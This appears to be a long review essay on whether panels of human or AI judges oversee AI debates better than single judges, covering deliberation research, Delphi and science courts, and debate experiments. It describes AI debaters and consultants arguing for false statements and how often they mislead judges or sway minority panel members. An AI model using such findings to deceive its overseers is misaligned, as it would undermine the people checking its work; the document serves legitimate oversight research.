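Whether the group's answer improves depends largely on who has influence. In Pilgrim and Becker's model, people repeatedly adjust their estimates towards those of others, and the group average shifts by

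shift = *c* × *r*,

measured in standard deviations of the first answers. Here *c* is how unevenly influence is spread, and *r* is the correlation between a person's influence and how far above or below the truth that person started. If everyone has equal influence, *c* is zero and the average stays put. If *c* is 0.5 and people who guess high tend to have more influence, with a correlation of 0.4, the average rises by 0.2 standard deviations. This helps if the group started too low, and does harm if it started too high. Influence for the most accurate members usually helps, but too much of it can make matters worse, because even the best member may be less accurate than the group's average.

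The model only blends the answers people start with, so it can't represent a group that discards its guesses and calculates a new answer, as the better chatroom groups did. A panel can improve in this way if its members exchange reasons, but not if they exchange only votes.

### Answers that one person can prove

Discussion helps most when one person can prove the answer to everyone else. For example, in the Wason selection task, a standard puzzle in the psychology of reasoning, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

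Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule doesn't require even numbers to have vowels behind them. Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 9% of students working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

A majority vote could not have produced this result when so few people start with the right answer. Discussion works because a member who sees why the 7 matters can demonstrate it with cards everyone can see, so the others don't have to trust that member's ability or confidence. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people in six studies to solve this task and to estimate how well individuals and groups would do. Most people, including specialists,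 underestimated how much discussion would help.

Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, compared different kinds of question. They tested 1,958 visitors to science fairs in eleven French towns, in crowds that averaged just under 60 people. Participants thought alone for five minutes, then talked to the people seated around them for ten. In one of the provable problems, a candy and a baguette cost €1.10 together, and the baguette costs €1 more than the candy. Many people answer that the candy costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A neighbour can refute the wrong answer in one sentence by pointing out that the baguette would then cost €1.10 and the total would be €1.20.

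On the provable problems, discussion improved both individual answers and the crowd's combined answer. On factual questions, such as how many lifts there are in the Empire State Building, it improved individual answers, while the combined answer either improved or stayed about the same. Mercier and Claidière also reanalysed an earlier experiment on logical and mathematical problems, in which the correct answer had majority support in 3 of 12 groups before discussion and in all 12 afterwards. In terms of Condorcet's theorem, discussion had raised group members' chance of being right from below one half, where majority voting does harm, to above one half, where it helps.

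Many disputes about an AI system's work have no proof that a layperson can follow. Anyone can check the postman's addition on the bridge panel, as with the baguette problem. Whether a concrete deck spreads weight evenly is more like the question about lifts, because the other judges may reasonably move towards a colleague who sounds well informed but can't confirm that she is right.

### Facts that only one member knows

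Groups do much worse when each member holds a different piece of the evidence. Suppose a teacher, a baker and a postman must choose between two heating systems for a school, based on five equally important facts. All three know that system B is cheaper to buy and quicker to install. Only the teacher knows that system A is quieter, only the baker knows that it burns less fuel, and only the postman knows that a local shop stocks its parts.

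| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Quieter | Cheaper, quicker to install | B |
| Baker | Burns less fuel | Cheaper, quicker to install | B |
| Postman | Local parts | Cheaper, quicker to install | B |
| All three together | Quieter, burns less fuel, local parts | Cheaper, quicker to install | A |

Each group member arrives with two facts favoring option B and one favoring option A. If the group begins with a vote, everyone chooses B and the meeting may end there. Weighting the votes by confidence or adding members with the same information would not change the result. Psychologists call this a hidden profile because only someone with all the facts can see that A is better.

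Stasser and Titus began this line of research in 1985, when they asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups picked the best candidate. When each member saw only some of that candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter of the groups picked that candidate, even though the members of each group together still had all the information.

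Part of the explanation is that more people can mention a fact that everyone knows. If each of *n* members mentions each fact they know with probability *p*, a fact that everyone knows comes up with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, but a fact that only one member knows comes up with probability *p*. With three members and *p* at 30%, each fact about system B has a 66% chance of coming up and each fact about system A has a 30% chance. The chance that all three facts about A come up is less than 3%. Doubling the panel to six people who all know the facts about B raises the chance for each of those facts to 88%, but the chance for each fact about A stays at 30%.

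People also tend to argue for the option they already preferred, and they give more weight to a fact that several members can confirm than to one that only a single member can vouch for. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups in which everyone had all the information.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) found that groups solved hidden profiles more often when their members initially preferred different options, even if nobody preferred the right one. Members who have to defend a choice have a reason to mention facts that a group already in agreement would never ask for. A panel could therefore have judges write down their reasons before the first vote, and ask each judge what they know that the others may not. Giving a specialist a fixed time to speak has a similar effect, because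 she can share what she knows without waiting for someone to bring it up.

### Five ways to organise experts and discussion

Procedures for consulting experts differ in whether the experts give the answer themselves or inform other people who do. In Delphi and the IDEA protocol, the experts are effectively the panel. In citizens' juries, deliberative polls and the science court, experts provide input and other people decide.

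| Procedure | Who selects the experts? | Can anyone question them? | Do they vote? | What have researchers measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | The organisers | Only in writing, through the organisers | Yes, through their estimates | Agreement; sometimes accuracy |
| IDEA | The organisers | Yes, they question one another | Yes, through their estimates | Accuracy against known outcomes |
| Citizens' jury | The organisers, often with an advisory group | Yes, the jurors can | No | Mostly recommendations and changes of view |
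| Deliberative poll | The organisers, with an advisory committee | Yes, the participants can | No | Opinions and factual knowledge, before and after |
| Science court | Each side picks its own advocates | Yes, the opposing side and the judges can | No | No record of verdicts to test |

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the **Delphi** method in the 1950s. The organisers recruit experts who never meet and send each the same questions. The experts reply anonymously, with reasons. The organisers return a summary of the answers and arguments, the experts revise, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle. The final result is usually the median answer. Because the replies are anonymous, experts don't have to defer to a famous colleague, but they also can't press one with follow-up questions.

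In an early application of Delphi, published in 1963, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the last round, the highest was about twice the lowest. Nobody knew the right number, so the exercise showed that Delphi produces agreement, but not whether the agreed answer was accurate.

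Better evidence comes from studies that measure accuracy on questions with known answers, though there are few of them. Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed such studies and found that Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of separate judgments in twelve, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary group discussion, Delphi was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two.

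**The IDEA protocol** is named for its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first researches the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a level of confidence that the range contains the truth. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers without names. The experts discuss why the answers differ, check that they have understood the question in the same way, and share evidence. Each then makes a second private estimate, without having to agree with the others, and the facilitator averages these estimates.

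Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) tested the protocol in a forecasting tournament on geopolitical events and reported that estimates generally improved after discussion. Participants exchange reasons, but their first answers are anonymous and they don't have to reach consensus, which removes two of the pressures to conform. Of the five procedures, this is the easiest to adapt for a panel of judges, who could give a verdict and a confidence level instead of a numerical range.

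**Citizens' juries** began in the United States in the 1970s. The organisers select one or two dozen people at random, usually balancing the group by age, sex and similar characteristics. Over several days, the jurors hear and question witnesses, deliberate with a facilitator and write recommendations. The organisers choose most of the witnesses, often with help from an advisory group that represents the different sides, and some juries can ask for more. Jurors can press a witness who avoids a point, which they couldn't do with a written briefing. But whoever selects the witnesses controls much of the evidence, and jurors who don't know the field may not notice what is missing.

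**Deliberative polls**, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, measure what a population would think if it had time to learn about an issue. The organisers survey a random sample, send it briefing material that an advisory committee has checked for balance, and bring the participants together for a weekend. The participants talk in small moderated groups, agree on questions and put them to panels of experts and politicians. They then fill in the same survey again, in private. The groups don't have to reach a verdict, so participants have less reason to give way to a majority.

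The first national deliberative poll, held in Britain in 1994, was about crime. After participants heard the arguments, the share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57% to 38%. This large change isn't evidence that their views became more accurate, since the poll had no independent measure of whether prison reduces crime.

**The science court** is the closest of the five to an AI debate before a panel. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed it in 1967 for public disputes about technology, and an American presidential advisory task force worked out a version in 1976. Each side appoints a scientific advocate, who lists the factual claims the case depends on. The opposing advocate accepts or challenges each claim. If they can't settle a challenged claim, they argue it before the judges and cross-examine each other. The judges are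 scientists from neighbouring fields who have no stake in the dispute. They rule in writing on the facts and leave the policy decision to elected officials.

Opposing advocates may also remedy hidden profiles, because each has a reason to bring up facts that the other side would leave out. This works only for facts that the advocates know and that help one of them, so a fact that embarrassed both sides might never come up. Of the procedures covered here, this one is the most like AI debate but has the least evidence behind it, because the proposal did not become a standing institution and there are no verdicts to compare with what later turned out to be true.

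### Accuracy, opinion and agreement

Lay deliberation on public questions has a long record, but very little of that record concerns accuracy. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) count more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies, juries and similar forums worldwide, and cite growing evidence that these forums reduce polarisation, build trust and produce well-reasoned recommendations. They also argue that the forums' value lies partly in the civic skills people practise there. These are good reasons to hold a citizens' assembly, but an oversight panel that approves a faulty bridge has failed, even if its members trust one another and write a careful report.

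Deliberative polls that quiz participants before and after deliberation come closer to testing accuracy. Participants usually know more facts by the end, which shows that laypeople can learn from briefings and experts in a weekend. But the quizzes cover questions whose answers the organisers already knew. An overseer needs people to judge correctly when experts disagree or when one is misleading the panel.

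The accuracy experiments have the opposite limitation. They have answer keys, but their questions are mostly short and their participants had little reason to mislead each other. In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, nobody gained by beating or deceiving another student. A different kind of incentive can make group decisions worse, which is the main finding of *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*. None of these experiments included a skilled advocate for the wrong answer.

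AI systems can also mediate discussions between people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine, a set of language models that reads each participant's written opinion, drafts possible group statements, predicts how each person would rank them and selects one by a simulated vote. Participants then criticise the statement and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Both results measure agreement, and most of the questions were about public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and had no correct answer.

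## Does a panel judge an AI debate better than one judge?

Research on AI debate began with single judges. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*) had 19 people at New York University, most of them from its debate team, argue and judge questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. Consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage. When GPT-4 did the arguing instead of people, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate no longer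 had an advantage. GPT-4 quoted little useful evidence and was bad at defending wrong answers, which left an opponent less to expose.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replaced the people with language models and took 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. They warn that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Against the harder baseline of a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and giving the judge the article worked better still. Without a hidden text, the benefit was small or absent, and a judge that was the same model as the debaters became less accurate.

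Kenton and colleagues also tested cases where the AI argued for its own choice of answer, which is closer to how a developer would use these protocols in training. A weak judge was about as likely to believe a lone consultant that had chosen the wrong answer as one that had chosen the right answer. With an opponent present, the judge was much better at spotting wrong choices, but it also rejected a few more right ones. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) concluded from the evidence that models were not yet very good at judging or debating.

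All these experiments used one judge per debate. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) had already combined AI advocates with a judge and an optional jury, but to evaluate language models. The most detailed experiment on panels as overseers is by Carro and colleagues (October 2026).

### How the panel experiment worked

Carro and colleagues wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false, on each of ten topics, such as nuclear fusion, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up because such flights were not viable. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. In the debate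 on this pair, one debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who had never heard of Concorde couldn't check the claim about it, because the instructions forbade looking anything up.

Before any of this, each judge chose between two broader statements, in this case that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The answers divided the judges into two roughly equal groups, one with a true prior belief and one with a false one. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had similarly split single human judges by their views on COVID-19, and found debate more accurate than consultancy in both groups. With a balanced sample, researchers can count how often debate corrects a mistaken judge and how often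 it misleads one who was right.

Judges then chose between the two specific statements before the debate, after it, and after any group stage, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 each time. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and kept 507 of their responses.

Two features of the materials affect how far the results can be trusted. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without having specialists check them, and at least one is debatable. They count it as true that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but that depends on what counts as an organ. They also required each debater to argue from the broader belief that went with its side, so the debater defending the false statement about American policy had to maintain that no reliable supersonic aircraft existed. A dishonest debater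 free to choose its own argument would probably pick one that is harder to refute, so the results may make debate look more effective than it is.

### What people gained from a debate

Among the 92 people who read a debate alone and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen of them switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it.

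Consultancy still raised people's confidence more than debate did. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after a consultancy and from 58 to 68 after a debate. Rahman and colleagues similarly found that, among judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence rose about twice as much after consultancy as after debate.

| Protocol | Unit counted | Number | Right at the start | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
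|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Person | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | Person | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a related question | Person | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | Person | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI systems | Person | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then majority vote | Group of three | 72 | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
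| Debate, then confidence-weighted vote | Group of three | 72 | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

The third row covers people who, after the debate, answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues take the similar final accuracy, 58.4% against 57.6%, as a sign that what people learn from a debate carries over to related claims. It may, but 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing in a sample of this size.

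### Does a vote beat a single judge?

The two voting rows have the highest accuracy and the largest gains, 19.4 points each. Carro and colleagues constructed these votes after the experiment by taking individual answers from people in three conditions who had read the same debate and sorting them into 72 groups of three. This is a reasonable way to study independent voting, since independent voters never need to meet. But the voting rows reuse answers from other rows of the table, so they aren't separate confirmation that debate works.

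The gain is also measured against the same groups' answers before the debate, so it does not measure whether three judges do better than one. Majority voting enlarges a change in accuracy that crosses 50%. Suppose a debate raises each judge's accuracy from 40% to 60%. Three independent judges voting by majority then go from 35.2% to 64.8%, as calculated earlier. The panel gains 29.6 points and the single judge gains 20, but the panel ends up only 4.8 points ahead because half of its extra gain comes from starting 4.8 points behind.

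The real groups follow this pattern. Of their 216 members, 43 switched to the right answer after the debate and 15 switched away from it, a net gain of 13.0 points in individual accuracy. These switches raised the groups' accuracy by 19.4 points.

Carro and colleagues tested each human panel protocol against its own starting point, but they report no test of voting against a single judge. The closest comparison is with individual judges after the debate, who were right 61.3% of the time when the researchers pooled the debate and discussion samples. Majority voting was right in 45 of 72 groups, or 62.5%. That difference of 1.2 points is smaller than the 1.4 points that one group contributes. Weighting votes by confidence raised the number of correct groups to 47.

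If three judges at 61.3% made independent errors, their majority would be right 66.7% of the time. People who have all read the same transcript probably share some errors, so the expected benefit is smaller. With 72 groups, the margin of error around 62.5% runs from roughly 51% to 73%, so the data are consistent with either no benefit or the full benefit that Condorcet's theorem predicts.

The table also shows how noisy these numbers are. Before the discussion began, people in the two discussion conditions read a debate and answered alone, just as the single judges did. Their accuracy at that point was 63.0% and 54.3%, compared with 57.6% for the single judges. Accuracy therefore differed by almost nine points across three samples that had received the same treatment, which is more than the majority vote's lead of about five points over the single-judge condition.

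The make-up of a group mattered far more than the voting rule. After the debate, the majority was right 83.3% of the time in groups where most members had begun with the true belief about the topic, and 41.7% of the time, up from 19.4%, in groups where most had begun with the false belief. Debate helped people who began with the false belief most, but a panel of them would still have been wrong more often than not. The overall figure of 62.5% therefore depends on the even mix that the researchers arranged, and a panel drawn from people who mostly share a misconception would do worse.

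An overseer could use reported confidence to decide which verdicts to accept and which to examine more closely. In the pooled sample, answers with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74.0% of the time. At a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75.0%, but only 27.6% of answers qualified. Sorting answers this way may be more useful than weighting, which got two extra groups right.

### What discussion added for people

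After reading the debate, 127 people discussed it in small chat rooms. Seven then switched away from the right answer and six switched to it, so accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. An overseer who relied on their confidence would have trusted these judges more after the discussion, even though they were no more accurate.

In the experiments where discussion helped small groups, the groups could usually demonstrate an answer or build an estimate from parts. In the chat rooms, however, everyone had read the same few hundred words, and nobody could look up whether Concorde existed or ask a specialist. A member who remembered seeing Concorde could say so, but the others had to take it on trust.

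The experiment is a fair test of a short conversation among laypeople with the same evidence, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from a panel that can question an expert or whose members know different things. The result also applies only to individuals, because Carro and colleagues scored each person's answer after the discussion and did not combine the answers in each room into a verdict. Navajas and colleagues had found their largest benefit from averaging the answers of several groups that had each talked separately, and nobody has tried the equivalent with debate panels.

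### Panels of one person and two AI systems

In the mixed panels, one person discussed the debate with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One model was given the true belief and the other the false one, and each argued for the statement that matched its belief. The people did not know that the other two panelists were AI systems. People's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion. During the discussion, nine people switched to the right answer and six switched away from it. None of these changes was statistically significant, and people in mixed panels did not improve significantly more than those who talked only to other people.

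In the appendix on mixed panels, the accuracy of AI members with the true belief rose from 83.7% to 98.8% after they read the debate, then fell to 88.4% after the discussion. The accuracy of those with the false belief rose from 22.1% to 32.6%, then fell to 24.4%. In both groups, the discussion reversed most of the gain from the debate. Average confidence stayed between 84 and 89 throughout, even in the group that was right less than a third of the time.

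Because the two AI members were on opposite sides, the discussion was more like a second, shorter debate in front of the same human judge than a panel in the usual sense. The two models gave different answers in about two thirds of the rooms. If the three members had voted, the human would have decided the verdict in those rooms, and the two models would have decided it in the rest. A better test of whether AI colleagues help a human judge would let the models form their own opinions first.

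### Why AI judges gained less from the debates

The AI judges had less room to improve, because they often chose the right statement before reading a debate. With no instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before the debate and 79.0% afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, the only significant gain among the five commercial models.

Smaller open models did worse. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and its answer depended heavily on which argument came first. It was right 67.7% of the time when the true side went first and 27.3% when the false side did. A majority vote among several such judges would have the same bias unless different judges saw the arguments in different orders.

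Kenton and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since debate helped their judges most when the debaters knew something the judge did not. The new experiment had no hidden text, but the human judges still lacked the relevant facts. Sonnet 4 knew most of them and was close in ability to the debaters.

To give AI judges false beliefs, Carro and colleagues wrote the beliefs into the model's instructions. The judge had to answer authentically from that perspective and set aside its general knowledge, but could revise the belief if the debate gave sufficiently strong reasons. Under these instructions, Sonnet 4's overall accuracy hardly changed after a debate, going from 52.3% to 50.8%. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for judges with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for those with the false belief. Among human judges with a false belief, accuracy had risen from 20.0% to 44.4%.

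I wouldn't read this contrast as just a difference in open-mindedness between people and models. The people were guessing about topics they hardly knew, and their average confidence before the debate was close to 60. The models were told to hold a view and also, somewhat in conflict with that, to give it up for good reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results may reflect how models trade off those instructions. The models also behaved differently from one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief went from 3.5% to 20.2% after the debate, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

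### Panels of AI judges

In each AI panel, the researchers gave one belief to a bare majority of judges and the opposite belief to the rest, two against one in panels of three and four against three in panels of seven. Panels of both kinds judged every debate. The "one model" panels below consist of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The "diverse" panels use five commercial models, and each judge has an invented demographic profile that includes attributes such as religion and political affiliation.

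| AI panel | Judges | Right before the debate | After the debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, one model | 3 | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| Majority vote, one model | 7 | 52.5% | 56.3% | |
| Confidence-weighted vote, one model | 3 | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| Confidence-weighted vote, one model | 7 | 63.1% | 62.1% | |
| Deliberation, one model | 3 | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Deliberation, one model | 7 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
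| Deliberation to consensus, one model | 3 | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Deliberation, diverse | 3 | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Deliberation, diverse | 7 | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The voting and consensus figures measure the accuracy of whole panels, while the other deliberation figures measure the accuracy of individual judges. Unlike the human results, these results include direct tests between panel protocols. Among panels of three judges running the same model, consensus was significantly less accurate in the end than every other protocol. The weighted vote was significantly more accurate than deliberation without consensus, but not significantly more accurate than a plain majority vote. As with the human results, no test compares a panel with a single judge. A single Sonnet 4 judge with an assigned belief was right 50.8% of the time after a debate, so a majority vote of three looks about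 three percentage points better.

Moving from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy under any protocol. This is weaker evidence against large panels than it seems, because the researchers added equal numbers of judges with true and false beliefs, which did not meet Condorcet's condition for larger panels to help. If every judge repeated its assigned belief, panels with a true majority would be right and the rest wrong, and accuracy would be 50% at any size. The actual votes came close to that. Panels of three reached the right verdict 95.5% of the time when most judges were assigned the true belief, and 12.1% of the time when most were assigned a false one.

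Other evidence also gives reason to doubt that more copies of one model would help. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of answers, with no debaters involved. It found that the best panel of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points, because the judges shared most of their errors.

The seven-judge weighted vote stands out at 62.1%, but it was already at 63.1% before the judges read the debate. Carro and colleagues think that confident minorities outweighed the majority more often in the larger panels. Sonnet 4 reported slightly higher confidence when its assigned belief was true, perhaps because the belief matched what the model already knew. The weights may reflect that knowledge, in which case the vote depends on the judge knowing the answer before the debate starts. An overseer can't count on that when the work is beyond the judge's ability.

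### The cost of requiring consensus

Requiring judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after deliberation. Almost all the loss came from panels where most judges held the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Carro and colleagues conclude that combining judges' independent answers is safer than forcing them to agree.

The conclusion is plausible, but the way they scored the panels explains some of the loss, and possibly most of it. They marked a panel wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in about 16 of the 386 panels (4.1%). A failure to agree can lower the score only if the panel's majority had been right beforehand, since otherwise the panel was already wrong.

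Altogether, 24 panels went from a right majority to a wrong verdict or none, and five went from a wrong majority to a right verdict. If all 16 deadlocked panels had first leaned towards the right answer, only eight panels switched from right to wrong, against five that switched from wrong to right. That is the most favourable case for consensus, and the number that switched to a wrong answer is probably between eight and 24. The distinction matters because an overseer can see that a panel is deadlocked and send its case to someone else, but has no such warning when a panel agrees on a wrong answer.

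The wording of the final question may also have mattered. Judges in the consensus panels had to report "what was the agreement between all judges", while those in the other deliberating panels had to say which statement was correct. A model could answer the consensus question accurately by naming the majority's view, even if it would have judged a different statement correct.

### When a minority gives way

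Judges in the minority were much more likely to change their answers than judges in the majority. In three-judge panels of one model, 25.1% of minority judges switched during deliberation, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the panel had to reach consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Some of this would happen in a good discussion too, because a judge who is alone in an opinion has reason to reconsider it, but the judges who switched would mostly be the ones who were wrong.

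| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

When all the judges on a panel were the same model, those who switched sides were more often the ones who had been right. Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect positions may be more persuasive in such panels, which would be a problem for debate because it relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. They also suggest that judges with a false belief may have committed to it more firmly. The evidence for either explanation is thin. In the three-judge panels, the difference in how often correct and incorrect minority judges switched was not significant, and the judges had been told what to believe.

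The reversal in diverse panels has firmer support. One-model and diverse panels differed in which kind of judge gave way, and this difference is too large to attribute to chance in panels of seven, but small enough to be chance in panels of three. Deliberation raised the accuracy of judges in diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while accuracy in the corresponding one-model panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. But the debate had first lowered the diverse judges' accuracy from 61.3% to 58.3%, a drop that may be chance, so debate and deliberation together raised it by only 3.0 points.

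The diverse panels did better, but they differed from the others in both models and demographic profiles, and Carro and colleagues say they cannot separate the two effects. I suspect the models mattered more, because a demographic profile such as "lifelong Republican" gives a judge no new information about a topic such as supersonic aircraft.

The five models also differed in how well they followed the instruction to hold a false belief. Judges given this instruction were least likely to follow it in the diverse panels, so some of them gave the right answer from the start. In diverse panels of seven where four judges had been told to hold the false belief, 53.3% of individual answers were still right after the debate. A judge who simply adopted the majority's answer in such a panel would often have been right.

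However, following the majority can't be the whole explanation. In one-model panels of seven with a true-belief majority, 57.3% of answers were right after the debate, a better starting point, yet deliberation still didn't help. Different models may have exchanged useful information. Testing this would require panels that vary the model and the profile separately, without assigned beliefs.

AI judges' confidence scores were a poor guide to which side was right. When one right and one wrong answer were drawn at random from judges with a true belief, the right answer had the higher confidence 83% to 89% of the time, depending on the protocol. Among judges with a false belief, this happened only 10% to 37% of the time. Those judges were usually less confident when they were right, so giving more weight to the confident ones would favour wrong answers. After deliberation, confidence no longer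 distinguished right answers from wrong ones in one-model panels, and it did so only slightly in diverse panels.

The researchers tried both kinds of vote only with copies of Sonnet 4, and they have no results for separate votes by different models. That arrangement should work best according to the theory of shared errors, and it would avoid any pressure on a minority to give way.

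## Do AI judges reason better when they confer?

Several language models can also form a panel without debaters, conferring on the same question or piece of work to grade before giving one answer. Researchers usually call this "multi-agent debate", but "discussion" describes it better because no model has a side to defend and no separate judge decides.

The best-known early version is from Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of one model each answered a question, read what the other copies had written, and answered again. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2024) replaced the copies with different models in *ReConcile*, which works like this:

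1. Each model answers separately, with an explanation and a confidence.
2. A program collects the answers and shows every model what the others answered, why, and how confidently. It adds a few examples of human explanations that had corrected a model's mistake before.
3. Each model answers again, with a new explanation and confidence.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the models agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds.
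5. A confidence-weighted vote settles the answer, after the program has scaled the confidences down, because language models tend to report too much.

Chen and colleagues reported gains of up to 11.4% over earlier methods. Later tests have mostly asked where such gains come from.

### Discussion or more samples?

A discussion in which five models each answer twice takes ten model calls, while a single judge takes one. Extra calls help even if the models never communicate. Language models vary in their answers, so a developer can ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. In an early test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy by 17.9 points, according to *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026). Discussion should therefore have to beat a vote among separate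 answers, which is much harder than beating one answer.

Conferring often fails to make AI judges reason better. In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), five agents answered questions and then discussed them. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) averaged those results over 14 combinations of model and test. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, the five agents' answers after discussion were right 71.5% of the time, and a vote on their answers before discussion was right 74.7% of the time. Discussion therefore improved on a single answer by 4.5 points but was 3.2 points less accurate than voting without discussion.

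The same audit covers nine studies of systems in which models communicate, some of them more elaborate than a discussion. In 123 comparisons the communicating system beat a single answer, and in 53 of these the lead vanished once the rival was a vote among several samples. *PACE* also gives a formula for how many separate samples a discussion costs. If *K* models answer *T* times, and from the second time on each reads the others' latest answers, the discussion uses as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as

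*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

samples, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. With five models, two rounds, and answers as long as the question, *k* is 10 + 20 × ½ = 20. So the fair rival to this small panel is a vote among twenty answers, four times as many as the panel has members. Few early experiments set the bar there.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round discussion among three agents with a single answer and with a vote over nine separate samples. Across 23 small models, discussion beat the single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and 5.7 on a test of common sense. Discussion had no advantage over the vote on GSM8K or MMLU, and it scored 2.3 points lower on the common-sense test.

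Some of the improvement could also come from being asked to think again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Where the copies disagreed, each answered again under three conditions: without seeing the others' answers, seeing only their answers, and seeing their answers with reasons. The majority vote was right 76.2% of the time at first, and 77.35% both when the copies exchanged reasons and when each reconsidered alone. Exchanging reasons used 57% more tokens.

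### Can one model do as well for less?

An overseer could ask one model for a longer answer instead of asking for several answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) gave three small models ten times the usual output limit and told them to work carefully, try several approaches and check the result. The table compares this with copies that revised their answers separately and copies that discussed them, all on hard MMLU questions. Average token counts are in brackets.

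| Model | One answer | One longer answer | Separate revision | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.3% (253) | 66.7% (619) | 66.7% (6,170) | 60.7% (17,401) |
| Ministral | 53.7% (786) | 70.0% (1,536) | 65.3% (12,831) | 62.0% (28,631) |
| Llama | 46.0% (290) | 46.7% (1,408) | 47.7% (7,009) | 45.0% (18,723) |

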